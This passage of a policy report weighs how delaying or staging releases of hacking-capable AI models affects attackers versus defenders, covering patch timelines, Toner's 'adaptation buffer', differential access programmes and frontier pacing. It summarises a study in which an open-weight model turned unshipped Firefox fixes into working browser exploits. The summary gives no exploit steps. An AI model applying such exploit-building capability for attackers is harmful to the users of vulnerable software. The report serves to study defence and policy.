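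Developers that the rule doesn't cover sometimes delay releases anyway. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Two weeks is too short to change the four cases much.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

The timing model treats hacking as one ability, but an attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit for it, while a defender mostly has to find and fix it. In June, Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Its estimate for GPT-5.5 was about three months.

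Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations published 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but spending on the search had also jumped, and earlier models were already good at finding flaws. If Mythos Preview was not much better at this, defenders can do much of their work with older models, while attackers gain more from the newest ones. A rule that held back only the ability to build exploits might then delay attackers more than defenders.

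Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot voluntarily reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before releasing its weights. The model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so it evidently kept a lot of hacking ability. Such reductions would also hinder defenders, who use working exploits to confirm flaws.

### How long repairs take

A head start prevents attacks only if defenders finish their repairs before it runs out. In May, Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That figure is probably too low, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and the average didn't yet include the slower repairs.

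Users then have to install the patch. By convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. If writing a patch takes two weeks and installing it takes 45 days, the total is about two months, so a three-month head start is enough for a flaw that defenders find in the first month. But the 45 days is only a convention, and there seems to be no good figure for how long users actually take to install patches.

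The backlog of unpatched flaws is a bigger problem. Open-source maintainers have recently fixed about three of Anthropic's reported flaws a day. At that pace, they would fix about 290 in three months and take almost four years to clear November's backlog. These projects would benefit much more from extra people to write patches than from a few more months of early access. A company repairing its own code could fix far more in the same time.

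Publishing a fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet shipped to users. The model built a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer, and the method worked against all six versions of the browser released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 of the 48 hours allowed.

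Firefox now ships updates every week. If a fix waits a full week for the next one, an attacker who needs 12 to 48 hours has five to six and a half days to attack, plus however long each user takes to update. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on Firefox, including the cost of setting up the experiment, and the attacks on the latest versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw that Mozilla has since fixed. A similar effort against Chrome failed. Still, for this kind of attack, getting updates to users a few days sooner could matter more than getting a frontier model a few weeks sooner.

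### What happened when attackers caught up

GLM-5.3 was a real test of the warnings about Mythos, because anyone could run it without effective safeguards. More than a month after Z.ai published the weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that little had visibly changed, and that releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have been more or less fine. Within weeks, so many critical flaws emerged that people began to talk of "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his judgment, though nervously, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of repair.

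The rush of disclosures in October doesn't show whether a delay would help attackers or defenders more. Defenders, too, were using better tools to look for flaws, so the disclosures could mean that they were catching up. It is also hard to tell which attacks used an open-weight model. As a result, there is no good estimate of how much harm one extra month of head start prevents, although every argument about delay depends on one.

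### Using the interval

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, makes the best-known case for treating the lag as time to prepare. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) starts from the fact that a given AI ability keeps getting cheaper after someone first achieves it. A government can monitor the few companies that train the largest models, but to keep a fixed ability from criminals for good, it would have to monitor more and more people as the cost fell.

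Nuclear controls have less of this problem. They were partly enforceable because weapons need enriched uranium, which the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* describes as a physical bottleneck. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed kept shrinking until anyone with a large plot of land came under suspicion.

Toner calls the time between a frontier model's arrival and the wide availability of an equivalent an "adaptation buffer". During it, governments and companies would train the operators of critical systems, build new defensive tools with the best models, and plan for recovery from large attacks. An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), also called for more work on adapting to dangerous abilities alongside efforts to limit them. She supports modest delays that lengthen the buffer,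 and better forecasts that let people start adapting sooner.

This plan suits defensive startups well, as long as they can use the best models during the buffer. A hold that also denied them access would waste part of that time. The plan's success depends on how much defenders can repair before the buffer ends, and the buffer has shrunk since Toner wrote of a lag of "months or years". She accepts that it could be too short, for instance if someone found a technique that suddenly made existing open models much better at hacking.

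Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software and protection against pandemics. An approval rule based on this idea would make it easy for deepfake detectors and patching tools to win approval. Tools that find software flaws are harder to classify, because they favour defence only if users install the repairs before attackers find the same flaws. Applying Buterin's approach therefore requires comparing the number of attacks each tool prevents with the number it makes possible, and nobody has those numbers for flaw-finding tools. In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin also considered an emergency power to cut the world's available computing by 90% to 99% for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

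### Letting defenders in first

Project Glasswing and Daybreak put the third case in the table into practice. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calls Glasswing a "differential access" programme in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, and wants governments to treat models like Mythos as an urgent national security risk. The third case is attractive because it is the only one of the four that gives any defender a head start.

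A head start for chosen defenders helps the public more when those defenders look after a larger share of vulnerable software. A three-month head start would average 1.8 months across all vulnerable software if they covered 60% of it, and 0.6 months if they covered 20%. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published an estimate of that share.

The programme also has to keep the model from leaking. If an attacker got hold of it after one month, the listed defenders' head start would fall from three months to one, and firms off the list would get the model two months after the attacker. A longer list covers more software but gives attackers more accounts to steal.

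Moussouris thinks developers should widen access as fast as they can. She argues that the flaws are the real danger, and that they remain in the software whether or not a filter makes them harder to find. Her argument is convincing for flaws that defenders can fix quickly, but weaker for a hospital that can't update its equipment for months, because a flaw it knows about is still open to attack. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. If so, giving attackers and defenders the model on the same day favours the attackers.

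### Slowing the frontier itself

Supporters of pacing want more time between big jumps in ability. They argue that the size of the head start matters less than when attackers get the ability. A three-month hold for everyone adds nothing to the head start in the table, but it gives defenders three more months to fix old flaws with the models they already have. Since defenders are mostly short of people to write and install patches, this argument is stronger than it appears from the table.

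The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says that slow human work used to create natural gaps between models, which gave researchers time to study each one and everybody else time to strengthen their systems. He says those gaps will close as AI automates its own development, and he wants the leading companies to agree on artificial ones. Dean Ball, who also signed the summer's open letter on pacing, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's.

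*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the success rate on hard challenges involving real software and hardware more than doubled, from 17% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% with GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges. If open-weight models keep trailing the frontier by as much as they do now, attackers could have one with Astra's abilities in 2027.

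The effect of pacing depends most on what developers outside the agreement would do. If American companies stopped for three months and open-weight developers continued at full speed, a seven-month lead would shrink to four, and defenders would have less warning of the next jump. If open-weight developers rely heavily on copying American models, they would slow down too and the lead would remain. Whether a nine-month hold would leave defenders behind also depends on whether open-weight developers would slow down.

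The case for giving defenders more time is stronger in biology, where developing a defense can take much longer than open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine took 11 months to become available after the company designed it. If an open-weight model that could help make a new pathogen came out seven months after a closed model with the same ability, a vaccine company that started work when the closed model came out would still need four more months. AISI measured the lag only for hacking, so it could be quite different in biology.
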